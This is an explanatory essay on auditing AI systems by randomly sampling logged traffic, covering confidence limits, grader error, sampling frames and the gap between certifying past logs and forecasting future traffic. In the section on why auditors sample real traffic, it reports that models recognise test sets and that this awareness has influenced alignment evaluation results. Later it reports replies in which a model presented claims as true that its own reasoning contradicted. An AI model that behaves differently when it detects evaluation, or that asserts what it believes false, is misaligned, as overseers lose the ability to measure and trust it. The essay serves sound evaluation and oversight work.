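# Random Samples of Logged AI Traffic and Claims About Future Traffic

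## Logs, random samples and the question an audit answers

Companies that run AI systems usually keep a log, a stored record of what users sent and what the system sent back. A busy system's log is too long for anyone to read, so an auditor who wants to know how often the system misbehaves reads a random sample and uses it to estimate the rate for the whole log. Financial auditors work the same way. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of American public companies, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in a class in order to evaluate the class. The same statistics apply to AI logs with little change. But people who commission an audit of an AI system often care more about how the system will behave in the coming months than about how it behaved last month, and a random sample of past traffic is much less useful for predicting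 that.

Suppose a chat service logged 10,000,000 inputs in November. That is a small log by the standards of the largest services. The Harvard Gazette (2025) put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 2.6 billion messages a day, or ten million in less than six minutes. An auditor drew 3,000 of the logged inputs at random, and a grader checked the reply to each and found no failures. What this result shows depends on the meanings of "input", "random", "grader" and "failure".

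### Why auditors sample real traffic

An auditor could ignore the log and run the system on a written test set, as most testing before release does, but the failure rate on a test set can be very far from the failure rate in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues graded real ChatGPT conversations and compared the results with scores on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the prompts about hate, and in 38 of every 100,000 replies to real users, a gap of roughly 400 times. A gap is expected, because OpenAI picked the prompts for their difficulty, but the test set also got the direction of some changes wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to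 19.7 per 100,000. Test sets also miss whatever their writers did not think of, and models can often recognise them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic as a test and almost 100% of the traditional tests. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Test sets are still better for very rare failures, because their writers can look for them deliberately, while a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a random sample of a million.

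### What the log holds

Engineers decide what a log records, and they may leave out the text of the conversation. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover what to record about one call to a model: the type of operation, the provider, the model's name, the length of the prompt and reply, any error, and an identifier for the conversation if one exists. Recording the messages is opt-in and carries a warning that they probably contain personal information. An auditor can learn from a log without messages that a request timed out, but not that the model gave dangerous advice.

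*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) gives a fuller list of what current systems typically log (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors) and argues that systems should record more. In its view, many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system over who is responsible for what, which no single output shows. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. In the November example, the service saved the full text of every message and reply.

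### What counts as one input

The auditor has to choose which unit to sample and grade. It could be a request, meaning one call to the model, or an assistant turn, meaning one complete reply, which may take several calls if the model uses tools. It could also be a whole conversation.

The same log can have several correct failure rates, depending on whether an auditor counts conversations or replies and how the replies are picked. Suppose a log holds 1,000 conversations, of which 990 have two replies each and 10 have a hundred replies each, and the model fails once in each long conversation and never in the short ones. Then 1% of conversations contain a failure, but only 10 of the 2,980 replies, or about 0.34%, are failures. An auditor who picks a conversation at random, then picks one of its replies at random, will find a failure 0.01% of the time, because there is a 1% chance of picking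 a long conversation and then a 1% chance of picking its one bad reply.

A version of this occurred in OpenAI's published statistics on ChatGPT use. An earlier study sampled conversations and then one message from each, while a later data release sampled messages directly. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* notes that the change altered some of the reported shares. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns with equal probability and kept the conversation up to that point as context. The November example follows their approach, so each input is one user message together with the conversation before it, and the output is the reply it received.

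### The frame

The logged population is the finite set of inputs, with their outputs, that the service recorded in a stated period under stated rules about what to include. The frame is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), described a frame as a collection of identifiable units, any or all of which an investigator may select and examine. An input missing from the frame cannot be selected, and the sample provides no information about it.

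In practice, sampling frames leave out a lot of traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), traffic through the programming interface, and any conversation with a file attached. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic. The frame for OpenAI's usage statistics also leaves out users under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. Leaving out deactivated and banned accounts hardly matters for a study of how people use ChatGPT, but it could matter a great deal for an audit of misuse, because the auditor would want to see inputs from people whom OpenAI banned for misuse.

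The frame can also be distorted without being obviously incomplete. OpenAI drew its 100,000 messages a month from a table that was already a sample, taken at a rate that changed over time, so the table had too many messages from some days and too few from others. OpenAI corrected for this by weighting messages by day. The correction was small, with no weight above 1.5, but an auditor who did not know about the earlier sampling would have had no reason to make it. In the November example, the frame is the complete list of 10,000,000 inputs.

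### Failures and graders

Deming used a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool" to show how vague ordinary words can be. The label doesn't specify whether the blanket is half wool by weight, and if so at what humidity, or whether the figure applies to each blanket or to the average over a month's production. It also leaves open whether a blanket with no wool at the top and all wool at the bottom would qualify. "Failure" is at least as vague. In GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues found 322 replies per 100,000 in which the model presented something as true while its reasoning indicated otherwise, and fewer than 5 per 100,000 with extremist content. An auditor could report either number as a failure rate.

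The failure rate therefore has to be defined as the share of inputs whose output a fixed grading procedure marks as a failure. The grader is the person, rule or model that makes that decision. "Fixed" means that the same instructions apply to every input and, if the grader is a model, that its version stays the same. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, with a written prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. They define their reported rates as the outputs of those procedures, which they had validated but which may be imperfect.

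How much the imperfection matters depends on how rare failures are. Suppose a grader catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand. If 0.1% of replies are really bad, the grader will mark about 0.18% of them, and more than half of its marks will be false alarms. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that faces this problem daily, and they give the standard correction:

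real rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of good items that it wrongly flags. Estimating *r* and *f* requires a separate set of expert-labelled items. In production, Pinterest prefers to leave the measured rate unadjusted and keep checking the grader against such labels. The November count of zero also includes only failures that the grader marked, so there may be others that it missed.

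### How the auditor draws the sample

In a simple random sample, every possible set of 3,000 inputs has the same chance of being drawn. The auditor numbers the rows in the frame from 1 to 10,000,000, has a computer pick 3,000 different numbers at random before anyone looks at the content, and pulls those rows.

Sampling theory requires every unit to have some chance of selection and the auditor to know that chance. Equal chances are convenient but not necessary. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, requires only that every unit have some chance. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues give a post a higher chance of selection if many people saw it or if a safety model scored it as risky. They then correct for the unequal chances by dividing each post's contribution by its probability of selection, so a post with ten times the chance counts for a tenth as much. The grader sees more violations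 for the same money, and the estimate still covers everything that users saw that day.

When someone picks a sample by judgment instead of at random, the share of failures in it has no known relation to the share in the log. Deming wrote that an estimate from such a sample is "worth no more than the reputation of the man that signs the report." hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, a practitioner's guide, recommends this kind of sampling for rare failures, looking among unusually long records, repeated attempts and known risky inputs. That is sensible advice for finding failures and learning what they look like.

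### What 95% confidence means

November's log might contain thousands of failures, and the 3,000 random draws might miss them all by chance. A confidence level describes how often such bad luck can mislead the auditor.

Before looking at any results, the auditor chooses a rule that turns the number of failures in the sample into an upper limit on the failure rate in the log. For no failures in 3,000, the usual rule gives a limit of about 0.1%. The rule has 95% confidence if, whatever the log's true failure rate, at least 95% of the possible samples would give a limit at or above that rate. If a thousand auditors each drew a separate sample of 3,000 from the same November log and applied the same rule, on average at least 950 of them would report a correct limit. The others would report a limit that is too low and could not tell this from their own samples.

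November is over, so its failure rate is a fixed number that either lies below the limit or does not. Chance governed only the draw, so this result does not mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate lies below the limit. To put a probability on the rate itself, the auditor would have to start from a prior opinion about which rates were likely, and the procedure uses none.

Williams and colleagues used the same logic to search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet listed. They had about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's traffic and assumed that their search would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times among them. They calculated that a new kind making up at least 0.00286% of traffic, or about one item in 35,000, would have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were as many as ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one because it appeared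 fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. The risk of the search failing to find a kind that did occur ten times is additional to that 5%.

### Two questions

People use the auditor's result, no failures in 3,000, to judge both how many of November's inputs failed and how many of December's will fail.

Drawing the sample at random justifies a claim about the logged traffic, up to the stated limit and confidence level, but not a claim about future traffic. Deming distinguished these two kinds of question. He called a study enumerative if someone will act on the material in the frame itself, as when a buyer tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. He called it analytic if someone will act on the process that produced the material, to affect what it produces later, as when a farmer picks a variety of wheat. To tell them apart, he imagined examining everything. A complete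 count answers an enumerative question, apart from any flaws in the method of measurement, but a complete count of last week's product still leaves an analytic question open.

If the auditor had graded all 10,000,000 of November's replies, they would know exactly how many the grader marks as failures in that month. They still wouldn't know the number for December, because none of December's inputs were in the frame and so none could have been selected.

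## What a random sample proves about the log

Finding no failures in 3,000 random draws from November's log lets us say with 95% confidence that at most 9,979 of its 10,000,000 inputs, or just under 0.1%, received a reply that the grader marks as a failure. This is a finite-population certificate, a claim that gives an upper limit on the failure rate in a named logged population at a stated confidence level. The limit comes from counting the possible samples.

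### Deriving the limit

Let *N* be the number of inputs in the log, *n* the number in the sample, and *K* the number of failures in the log. *K* is unknown but fixed, and the only randomness is in which *n* rows the computer picks. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses the same setup to put an upper limit on the number of relevant documents that a search has missed. The mathematics is identical with failures in place of missed documents.

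Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, all equally likely. A sample with exactly *x* failures contains *x* of the *K* failures and *n* − *x* of the other *N* − *K* inputs. If *X* is the number of failures that the auditor finds, then

P(*X* = *x*) = C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*)

The number of failures in a random sample drawn from the log without replacement follows the hypergeometric distribution. For example, if a log of ten inputs contains two failures, 56 of the 120 possible samples of three contain no failure, so an auditor who draws three inputs would miss both failures 47% of the time.

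The formula gives the chance of each result for a known *K*. The auditor has the opposite problem, a known result and an unknown *K*, and solves it by trying different values of *K* and discarding those that would make the result too improbable. For a clean sample of 3,000 from the November log, the chances are:

| Failing inputs in the log | Chance that 3,000 draws find none |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 74% |
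| 5,000 | 22% |
| 9,979 | 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 0.25% |

If the log contains 9,979 failures, the chance of a sample with no failures is just above 5%. At 9,980 it is just below 5%, so the auditor rules out 9,980 or more failures and sets the limit at 9,979. For a sample with *x* failures, the limit is the largest number of failures in the log, *K*, for which P(*X* ≤ *x*) is at least 5%.

To see why this rule has 95% confidence, suppose the log contains *K* failures. The limit is too low only if the auditor finds so few failures that the rule discards *K*. Let *c* be the largest number of failures in the sample for which this happens. The rule discards *K* when the sample has *c* failures only because P(*X* ≤ *c*) is below 5%, so the limit is too low less than 5% of the time. This holds for every *K*, so the auditor doesn't need a prior estimate of the number of failures.

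In *SemReuse* (2026), Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues use the same bound in a system that searches large document collections with a language model. The system reuses old answers to save money, then checks a random sample of the reused answers. The researchers note that "No distributional or asymptotic approximation is required," so the bound holds for small samples and very rare failures, where bell-curve formulas work badly. Anyone who also wants a lower limit can use the R package that accompanies Bartroff, Lorden and Wang's *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (2021). The package computes exact two-sided intervals with the smallest possible average size.

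### How much grading a limit costs

For a clean sample of *n* replies from a large log, the 95% limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean replies, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956.

A cleverer audit design can't avoid most of this grading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider any audit whose 95% confidence holds for every possible log, including audits that use earlier grades to choose the next reply. Suppose a log of ten million replies contains no failures. To almost always certify that it contains fewer than 10,000, such an audit has to grade about 950 replies on average. Simple random sampling needs about three times as many. A safety model's risk scores can help an auditor find failures faster, but they can't reduce the grading below this minimum unless the auditor assumes that the scores are informative.

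The cost also rises quickly if the sample isn't clean:

| Failures found in 3,000 | 95% limit on failing inputs | As a rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9,979 | 0.100% |
| 1 | about 15,800 | 0.158% |
| 3 | about 25,800 | 0.258% |

Three failures in 3,000 is a rate of 0.1%, so the best single guess for the log is 10,000 failures. The limit is about two and a half times as high because a sample of 3,000 from a log with 25,800 failures would still contain three or fewer about one time in twenty.

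An auditor may also want limits for several kinds of failure from the same sample. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds. With 20 separate 95% limits, the chance that at least one is wrong could be far above 5%. The standard remedy is to divide the 5% among them, so that each limit has a 0.25% chance of being too low. The chance that any of the 20 is too low is then at most 5%. If the 3,000 replies contain no failure of any kind, this raises each limit only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

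### Small logs and complete counts

Now suppose the log contains only 10,000 inputs and the auditor again draws 3,000 and finds no failures. Each failing input had a 30% chance of being drawn, so the chance of missing all of them is roughly 0.7 raised to the number of failures. For eight failures this is 5.8%, and for nine it is 4.0%. The limit is therefore eight failures, or 0.08% of the log.

The limit is lower than November's 0.1% because the auditor has seen a large part of the log. Survey statisticians account for this with the finite population correction, which Crowhurst and Zhang (2026), in *Finite Population Sampling as n → N*, write as

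variance of the sample average ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*) × *s*²/*n*

Here *s*² measures how much the individual values vary, and the factor in brackets is the correction. The correction is 0.7 for the small log and 0.9997 for November's, where it makes almost no difference. A log of a billion inputs would have given practically the same 0.1% limit. For a large log, precision depends on the number of replies the auditor grades and hardly at all on their share of the log.

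Crowhurst and Zhang tested the formula by drawing repeated samples from artificial populations of ten million numbers. When the samples covered 99% of a population, the variance of their averages was about a hundredth of what the formula gives without the correction, and the results matched the full formula throughout. When the samples included the whole population, the correction was zero and the only remaining variation came from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. An auditor who grades all 10,000,000 replies likewise has no sampling error.

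### Why heavy users do not matter

Many statistical methods assume that observations are independent, but the entries in AI logs are far from independent. People rephrase the same question several times, software sends thousands of near-identical requests, and a broken tool can spoil every reply for an hour.

None of this affects the certificate. Suppose one user wrote 9,979 inputs on a single afternoon and every reply failed. The sample would have a 5% chance of missing all of them, the same as if 9,979 people had written them over the month. The derivation used only the number of failing rows and the fact that every set of 3,000 rows was equally likely to be drawn. The limit for the whole month would also be just as valid if the failure rate had doubled halfway through November. Who wrote the failing inputs does matter for a forecast, because that one user may not come back.

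The auditor does have to draw inputs individually, though. Drawing 300 conversations and grading ten inputs from each gives 3,000 grades but not a simple random sample of 3,000 inputs. If all 3,000 inputs are clean, the result might be little more informative than 300 clean separate draws, which give a limit of about 1%.

### What the certificate does need

What a random sample proves about the log depends on four conditions. The audited company must be unable to influence the random draw, the log must stay unchanged, the list from which the sample is drawn must include every record in the log, and the grading method must stay the same.

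A large sample does not correct for biased selection. *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* (Elliott and Valliant, 2017) gives the example of the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that collected 2.3 million postal responses before the 1936 presidential election and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. The magazine had mostly reached its own subscribers and people with cars and telephones, who were richer than the average voter. Without random selection, drawing conclusions about the population from the sample requires a model of how the two are related, and that model may be wrong.

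A company could also cheat with a good random number generator by rerunning it whenever it disliked the sample. With 9,980 failures in the log, each draw has about a 5% chance of being clean, so a company that made 14 draws would have at least one clean sample to submit about half the time. To prevent this, the company can publish a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a row, and the auditor can then generate the row numbers only once.

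Freezing the log also keeps rows from disappearing between the draw and the grading. Suppose users have deleted 60 of the 3,000 selected conversations, or 2% of the sample. If the auditor replaces them with other rows, the certificate no longer covers deleted conversations, which may well be worse than average. If the auditor wants to keep covering them, the safe course is to count all 60 as failures, which raises the limit about 25-fold, from 0.1% to about 2.5%.

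The grader has to give one verdict on each reply. A model grader may give different verdicts on different runs, so Tran-Truong and colleagues either fix the model, its prompt and its settings or store the first answer and reuse it. As a check, they repeated 200 answers from each of four models, and every repeat matched the original.

The definition of a failure also has to be final before anyone looks at the results. Suppose the grader marks three replies as failures, and the company argues that all three involved an ambiguous rule that should be rewritten. Rewriting the rule would cut the limit from 25,800 to 9,979. The company may be right about the rule, but the auditor would have to test the new version on a fresh sample, because the old sample helped shape it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari likewise require that results used to design a document search not also be used to certify it.

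### Failures the grader misses

The certificate puts an upper limit on the number of replies the grader marks, which may be much smaller than the number of bad replies. If the grader catches at least a share *r* of the bad replies in the log, the log contains at most the certificate's limit divided by *r*. For November, the limit of 9,979 becomes 12,473 (about 0.12% of the log) if the grader catches 80% of bad replies, and 49,895 (0.5%) if it catches 20%. False alarms can only make this limit looser, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out for their own version of the correction.

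A catch rate of 20% is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that graded AI agents handling transactions for real customers, and found that the grader caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. The share of individual bad replies it caught could be higher or lower.

The correction that Pinterest's engineers give, (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), doesn't help when the grader finds no failures in the sample. With a measured rate of zero, a catch rate *r* of 80% and a false-alarm rate *f* of one per thousand good replies, it produces a failure rate of −0.125%. *Catching One in Five* also encountered a measured rate of zero, and concluded that a 0% rate from a model grader cannot set any limit on the true rate without independent human labels. This is right if nobody knows *r*, because a grader that never marks anything would also have reported no failures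 in 3,000.

Even when the measured rate is above zero, the corrected estimate can vary widely if the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/*J*², where *J* = *r* − *f* measures the grader's quality. Cutting the catch rate from 80% to 20% makes the variance about 16 times larger and the margin of error about four times wider.

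The catch rate usually comes from a calibration set, a collection of replies whose correct verdicts are already known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses one, as does *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which adds an adaptive way of building the set that narrows the resulting interval. But if 0.1% of replies are bad, a random calibration set of 1,000 will contain about one bad reply, too few to estimate the catch rate. The auditor can add known failures from elsewhere, such as user complaints or deliberate tests, but then has to assume that the grader catches the log's failures equally often. Failures that somebody has already noticed are probably easier to catch.

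Alternatively, people can grade a random part of the sample. If experts read 300 replies and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on the share of replies they would call failures is about 1%. This limit is ten times weaker than the certificate based on the model's grades, but it doesn't depend on the model's catch rate.

### Recorded replies and fresh ones

The certificate covers the replies that users received. The same inputs could get different replies on another run, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose 50,000 of November's inputs each had a one in ten chance of a bad reply. About 5,000 of the recorded replies would be bad, and the other 45,000 inputs would count as successes, although any of them might fail if someone ran it again.

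An auditor may be more interested in the underlying rate, meaning the average chance of failure if the service generated a new reply to every input under the same conditions. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how to get from one to the other. If the service generated all *N* replies independently, the recorded rate and the underlying rate differ by at most

√( ln(2/*β*) / 2*N* )

except with probability *β*. For ten million replies and a *β* of 1%, the difference is at most about 0.05 percentage points. Adding it to the certificate gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the underlying rate, with 94% confidence, since the 1% comes on top of the original 5%.

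Unlike the certificate, the step assumes that replies fail independently of one another. Real replies are connected, because an early mistake becomes part of the input for the rest of the conversation, and one faulty search tool can affect thousands of replies in the same way. If many failures share a cause that happened to be absent in November, the recorded rate could be much further below the underlying rate than the formula allows.

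Running the inputs again and grading the new replies does not settle the matter either, because the original conditions are difficult to recreate. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer inputs that it had already answered in ChatGPT, and for some kinds of failure the new rates were far from the original ones. They suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the new replies and the software that ran ChatGPT, which they have since addressed. Tool use is harder to reproduce, because web pages and files change after the original conversation. In a separate test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, another model imitated the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from the time. The new failure rates there were similar to the recorded ones. An auditor who has the recorded replies should grade those and treat regenerated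 ones as evidence about a slightly different system.

### Traffic outside the frame

Everything so far concerns the inputs the auditor could have drawn. Elliott and Valliant distinguish between the population a study is meant to describe, the part its method could reach, and the smaller part it actually covers. For an AI service, these might be everything people did with it in November, everything it logged, and whatever remained after the company filtered the log.

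OpenAI's study shows how much filtering can remove. Williams and colleagues excluded enterprise and API traffic, among other things, and looked only at the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the sample ran from 12 to 26 March 2026. A certificate based on that sample would cover two weeks of some customers' use of one kind of model, which is only part of ChatGPT's traffic for March.

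These restrictions are reasonable for a study of forecasting, and several of them protect privacy. But they matter for a certificate, because the missing traffic is not a random part of all traffic. A business that sends contracts through the API uses the model differently from someone asking for a recipe, and either use could have the higher failure rate.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from inside a selected set, however many there are, put no useful limit on what lies outside it, so grading more of the frame cannot fill the gap. Two versions of November could be identical inside the frame, while every reply outside it was fine in one version and a failure in the other. The auditor would see the same sample in both, so any limit that is valid for both has to allow for every reply outside the frame being a failure. If the November service had also handled 2,500,000 inputs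 through its programming interface and left them out of the frame, the certificate's limit would be 2,509,979 failures among 12,500,000 inputs, or about 20%.

The auditor can address this by sampling the missing traffic as well. If the auditor draws 3,000 inputs from those 2,500,000, again finds no failures, and gives each of the two samples half of the 5% risk of error, the limit for all 12,500,000 inputs is about 0.12%. This works only if the service stored the extra traffic and lets the auditor see it. Otherwise, the auditor cannot determine those inputs' failure rate in November by sampling the rest.

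## The extra assumption behind any claim about next month

A company deciding whether to keep its chat service running through December will want to use November's audit as a forecast. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The auditor drew 3,000 inputs at random from November's log and found no failures.
2. So November's failure rate was at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.
3. November's and December's traffic come from one stable process.
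4. So December's failure rate will be at most about 0.1%.

Step 2 follows from step 1 by counting the possible samples. Step 4 also needs step 3, which is a claim about users, software and events over two months, none of which the auditor's random sampling affects. People often leave step 3 unstated, so the 95% seems to apply to December as well.

### What the random draw can predict

Random selection does support one kind of prediction, about the logged inputs that the auditor did not draw. Zhang, Sanguiao-Sande and Lee illustrate this in *Design-based predictive inference* with a population of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 6, from which a statistician draws two. If the sample is 1 and 2, its average is 1.5 and the other two numbers average 4.5. If the sample is 3 and 6, the averages are reversed. Over all six possible samples, the numbers drawn and the numbers left out both average 3, so the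 sample average is an unbiased prediction of the average of the numbers left out. This works because the draw decides both which numbers are in the sample and which are not.

A fifth number that will not exist until next month could be 2 or 2,000 without changing the six possible samples or their chances. Likewise, December's traffic and any traffic missing from the frame have no effect on which samples can be drawn or how likely each one is. The same November traffic could come before a December with no failures or one in which a faulty update spoils every reply, so the sample alone cannot support an upper limit below 100% on December's failure rate.

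Randomized experiments have a similar gap. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, consider six units, three of which receive a treatment. Each unit has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, both between 0 and 1, and the experimenter sees only one of the two. From the data alone, the average effect of the treatment could be anywhere from −1/6 to 5/6, and knowing that the experimenter assigned the treatment at random does not narrow this range. To narrow it, they assume that the average of the unseen outcomes is within some distance *K* of the average of the seen ones, and show how the conclusion changes with *K*.

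An auditor could treat December the same way. If the failure rate rises by at most *K* from November to December, the December limit is 0.1% plus *K*. Kline and Masten can calculate the probability of a given imbalance because the experimenter knows the chance of every possible assignment. The auditor can't, because inputs weren't randomly assigned to months, and so has to get *K* from knowledge of the service.

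### Questions that a complete count leaves open

Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, noticed the same problem with censuses. A census has to include everyone to serve its legal function of counting the population on a certain date. But people also use it to make scientific generalizations and decisions. Deming and Stephan argued that a census is only a sample for those purposes, because people are using data about the past to draw inferences about the future. They added that a sample may be preferable to a census because it takes less time to process. For the chat service, 3,000 replies graded in the first week of December may be a better guide to the rest of that month than a complete count that arrives in March.

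*Sample survey theory and methods*, a historical survey from Statistics Canada, credits Deming and Stephan, and a 1953 paper by Deming, with making explicit the distinction between enumerative and analytic uses of data. Under the test Deming gave in 1975, a question is enumerative if examining 100% of the frame would settle it and analytic if it would not, so step 2 of the argument is enumerative and step 4 is analytic. His main example of an enumerative study was the American census as a basis for seats in Congress. The number of seats depends on how many people live in an area, not on why they live there, whereas a forecast for December depends on why November's replies failed or succeeded.

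In an enumerative study, the statistician can reduce the sampling error to any level by taking a larger sample. Deming held that in an analytic study the statistician cannot calculate the risk of a wrong decision, because nobody can collect enough data to predict future conditions or how the process will perform in them. He quoted a letter from a large airline, which promised that nine of its new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service. Those tests could not cover all future conditions, so Deming resolved to make the experts on his own projects state in advance the range of stress that each test would cover.

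Deming still thought forecasts could be useful. A railway that carried iron ore pellets had found, in two years of tests, that the number of loaded cars in a train had little to do with the average weight of pellets per car. The railway's engineers and accountants used this result for planning because they were confident that roughly the same relationship would hold in the following years. Their confidence came from knowing how the railway loaded its trains, and Deming's point was that statistical theory could not have given it to them.

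### The same limit for December

To calculate something about the future, statisticians usually imagine a larger population behind the data. Kline and Masten trace the idea at least to 1908, when the statistician who published as "Student" assumed a random sample from an indefinitely large population and added in a note that the population "need not actually exist." It is now called a superpopulation, a hypothetical random process assumed to have produced the logged inputs and to keep producing future ones. Under this assumption, November's log is a sample from the process, and the auditor's 3,000 inputs are a sample of that log.

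A superpopulation is useful for forecasting only if it links the two months. The simplest link is exchangeability, the assumption that inputs could be reordered, even across the two months, without changing any probability. Here an "input" includes the reply and the grader's verdict on it.

Suppose December will also have 10,000,000 inputs. Adding the 3,000 that the auditor graded makes a pool of 10,003,000. If the inputs are exchangeable, the graded 3,000 are equivalent to a simple random sample from this pool, however many failures it contains. The auditor can therefore use the same hypergeometric formula, with 10,003,000 in place of 10,000,000. The 95% limit is 9,982 failures in the pool, and all of them could be in December because the graded inputs contain none.

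The limit is 9,979 failures for November and 9,982 for December. Both round to 0.1%, so an auditor could report the same figure and confidence level for either month. Both statements would need an honest draw, a frozen log and a fixed grader, but the December statement would also need an assumption about every user who arrives and every software update that month.

Exchangeability is such a strong assumption that it makes the random draw unnecessary. If the order of inputs carried no information, the first 3,000 inputs on the morning of 1 November would predict December as well as a random sample of 3,000 from the whole month. Few auditors would accept those first 3,000 as a sample, because the people who write at that hour may not be typical of November. If one morning may differ from the rest of its month, November may also differ from December.

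A weaker assumption is that whole months are exchangeable, so that November and December could be swapped even though their individual inputs could not. Then the chance that December has the higher failure rate is at most 50%, since November is equally likely to have it. Adding the 5% risk that the November limit was too low gives a total risk of at most 55%, so the auditor could claim only 45% confidence that December's rate will be at most 0.1%.

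An auditor who keeps the timestamps can partly check exchangeability from the sample. Deming pointed out that swapping two observations leaves the average, the variance and most other standard statistics unchanged, so a report that gives only these omits any information in the order. He recommended plotting the data in sequence first. Suppose an auditor finds three failures in a sample of 3,000, all from the last three days of November. If traffic was even over the month and order did not matter, the chance of all three falling in those days would be one in a thousand. The certificate would be the same as for three failures spread over the month, but the forecast for December should be much worse. Failures spread evenly over November would still not rule out a change on 1 December.

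### When the rate varies from month to month

A more realistic model lets each month have its own failure rate. Suppose these rates vary independently around a long-run average, with variance *T*, and the auditor uses the rate in the November sample as the forecast for December. The forecast can then be wrong for three reasons. The sample may differ from the log, November may have been an unusual month, and December may be one. If *S* is the sampling variance, then

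variance of the forecast error = *S* + *T* + *T* = *S* + 2*T*

For a simple random sample of *n* replies from a large log with failure rate *p*, *S* is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Grading more replies reduces *S* but does not change 2*T*.

To see how much this matters, suppose the long-run failure rate is 0.1% and monthly rates have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.05 percentage points. Many months would then fall between 0.05% and 0.15%. The errors in this table are standard deviations, in percentage points:

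| Replies graded in November | Error about November | Error about December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.058 | 0.091 |
| 30,000 | 0.018 | 0.073 |
| 300,000 | 0.006 | 0.071 |
| all 10,000,000 | 0 | 0.071 |

The first tenfold increase in grading removes about a fifth of the forecast error, and further grading has almost no effect. Even an auditor who graded the entire log would typically miss December's rate by about 0.07 percentage points, which is most of the long-run rate.

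In this framework, treating individual inputs as exchangeable means assuming that *T* is practically zero. Every input then has the same chance of failing. If that chance is 0.1%, a month of 10,000,000 inputs has 10,000 failures, give or take about 100. An auditor who applies November's limit to December unchanged is assuming that *T* is zero without having measured it.

Estimating *T* takes samples from several months. The auditor has only November's, which give a single monthly rate and so can't show how much the rate varies from month to month. Variation between days or between users within November is a different quantity. Gelman (2014) makes a similar distinction in a blog post about predicting next year's data, replying to a reader who had confused variation among units within a year with variation from one year to the next. The rate could hold steady throughout November and *T* could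 still be large if the changes that matter come from new model versions, which the company might release every few months.

The factor of two assumes that the months are independent. If the rates in neighbouring months are positively correlated, with correlation *ρ*, the second term shrinks to 2*T*(1 − *ρ*). So last month is often a decent guide to next month, even for a service whose failure rate varies widely over a year. But one month of data can't be used to estimate *ρ* either. And if the rate is rising steadily, the forecast will be too low on average, an error that this variance doesn't include.

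### Failures that arrive together

A forecast depends on who wrote the failing inputs, although the certificate for November did not. Suppose the log contains 10,000 failures, or 0.1% of its inputs. They could have come from 10,000 people who each had one failure, or from ten people who each ran a script that failed 1,000 times. In both cases, assume that such people arrive independently of one another, at the same average rate every month.

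The number of random arrivals in a month has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. If failures arrive one at a time, a typical month has 10,000 failures, give or take 100. If they come from scripts, a typical month has ten such users, give or take about three, and so 10,000 failures, give or take about 3,200. The standard deviation of the monthly rate rises from 0.001 to 0.032 percentage points. In general, if failures come in batches of *c*, the standard deviation is √*c* times larger than if they arrive one at a time.

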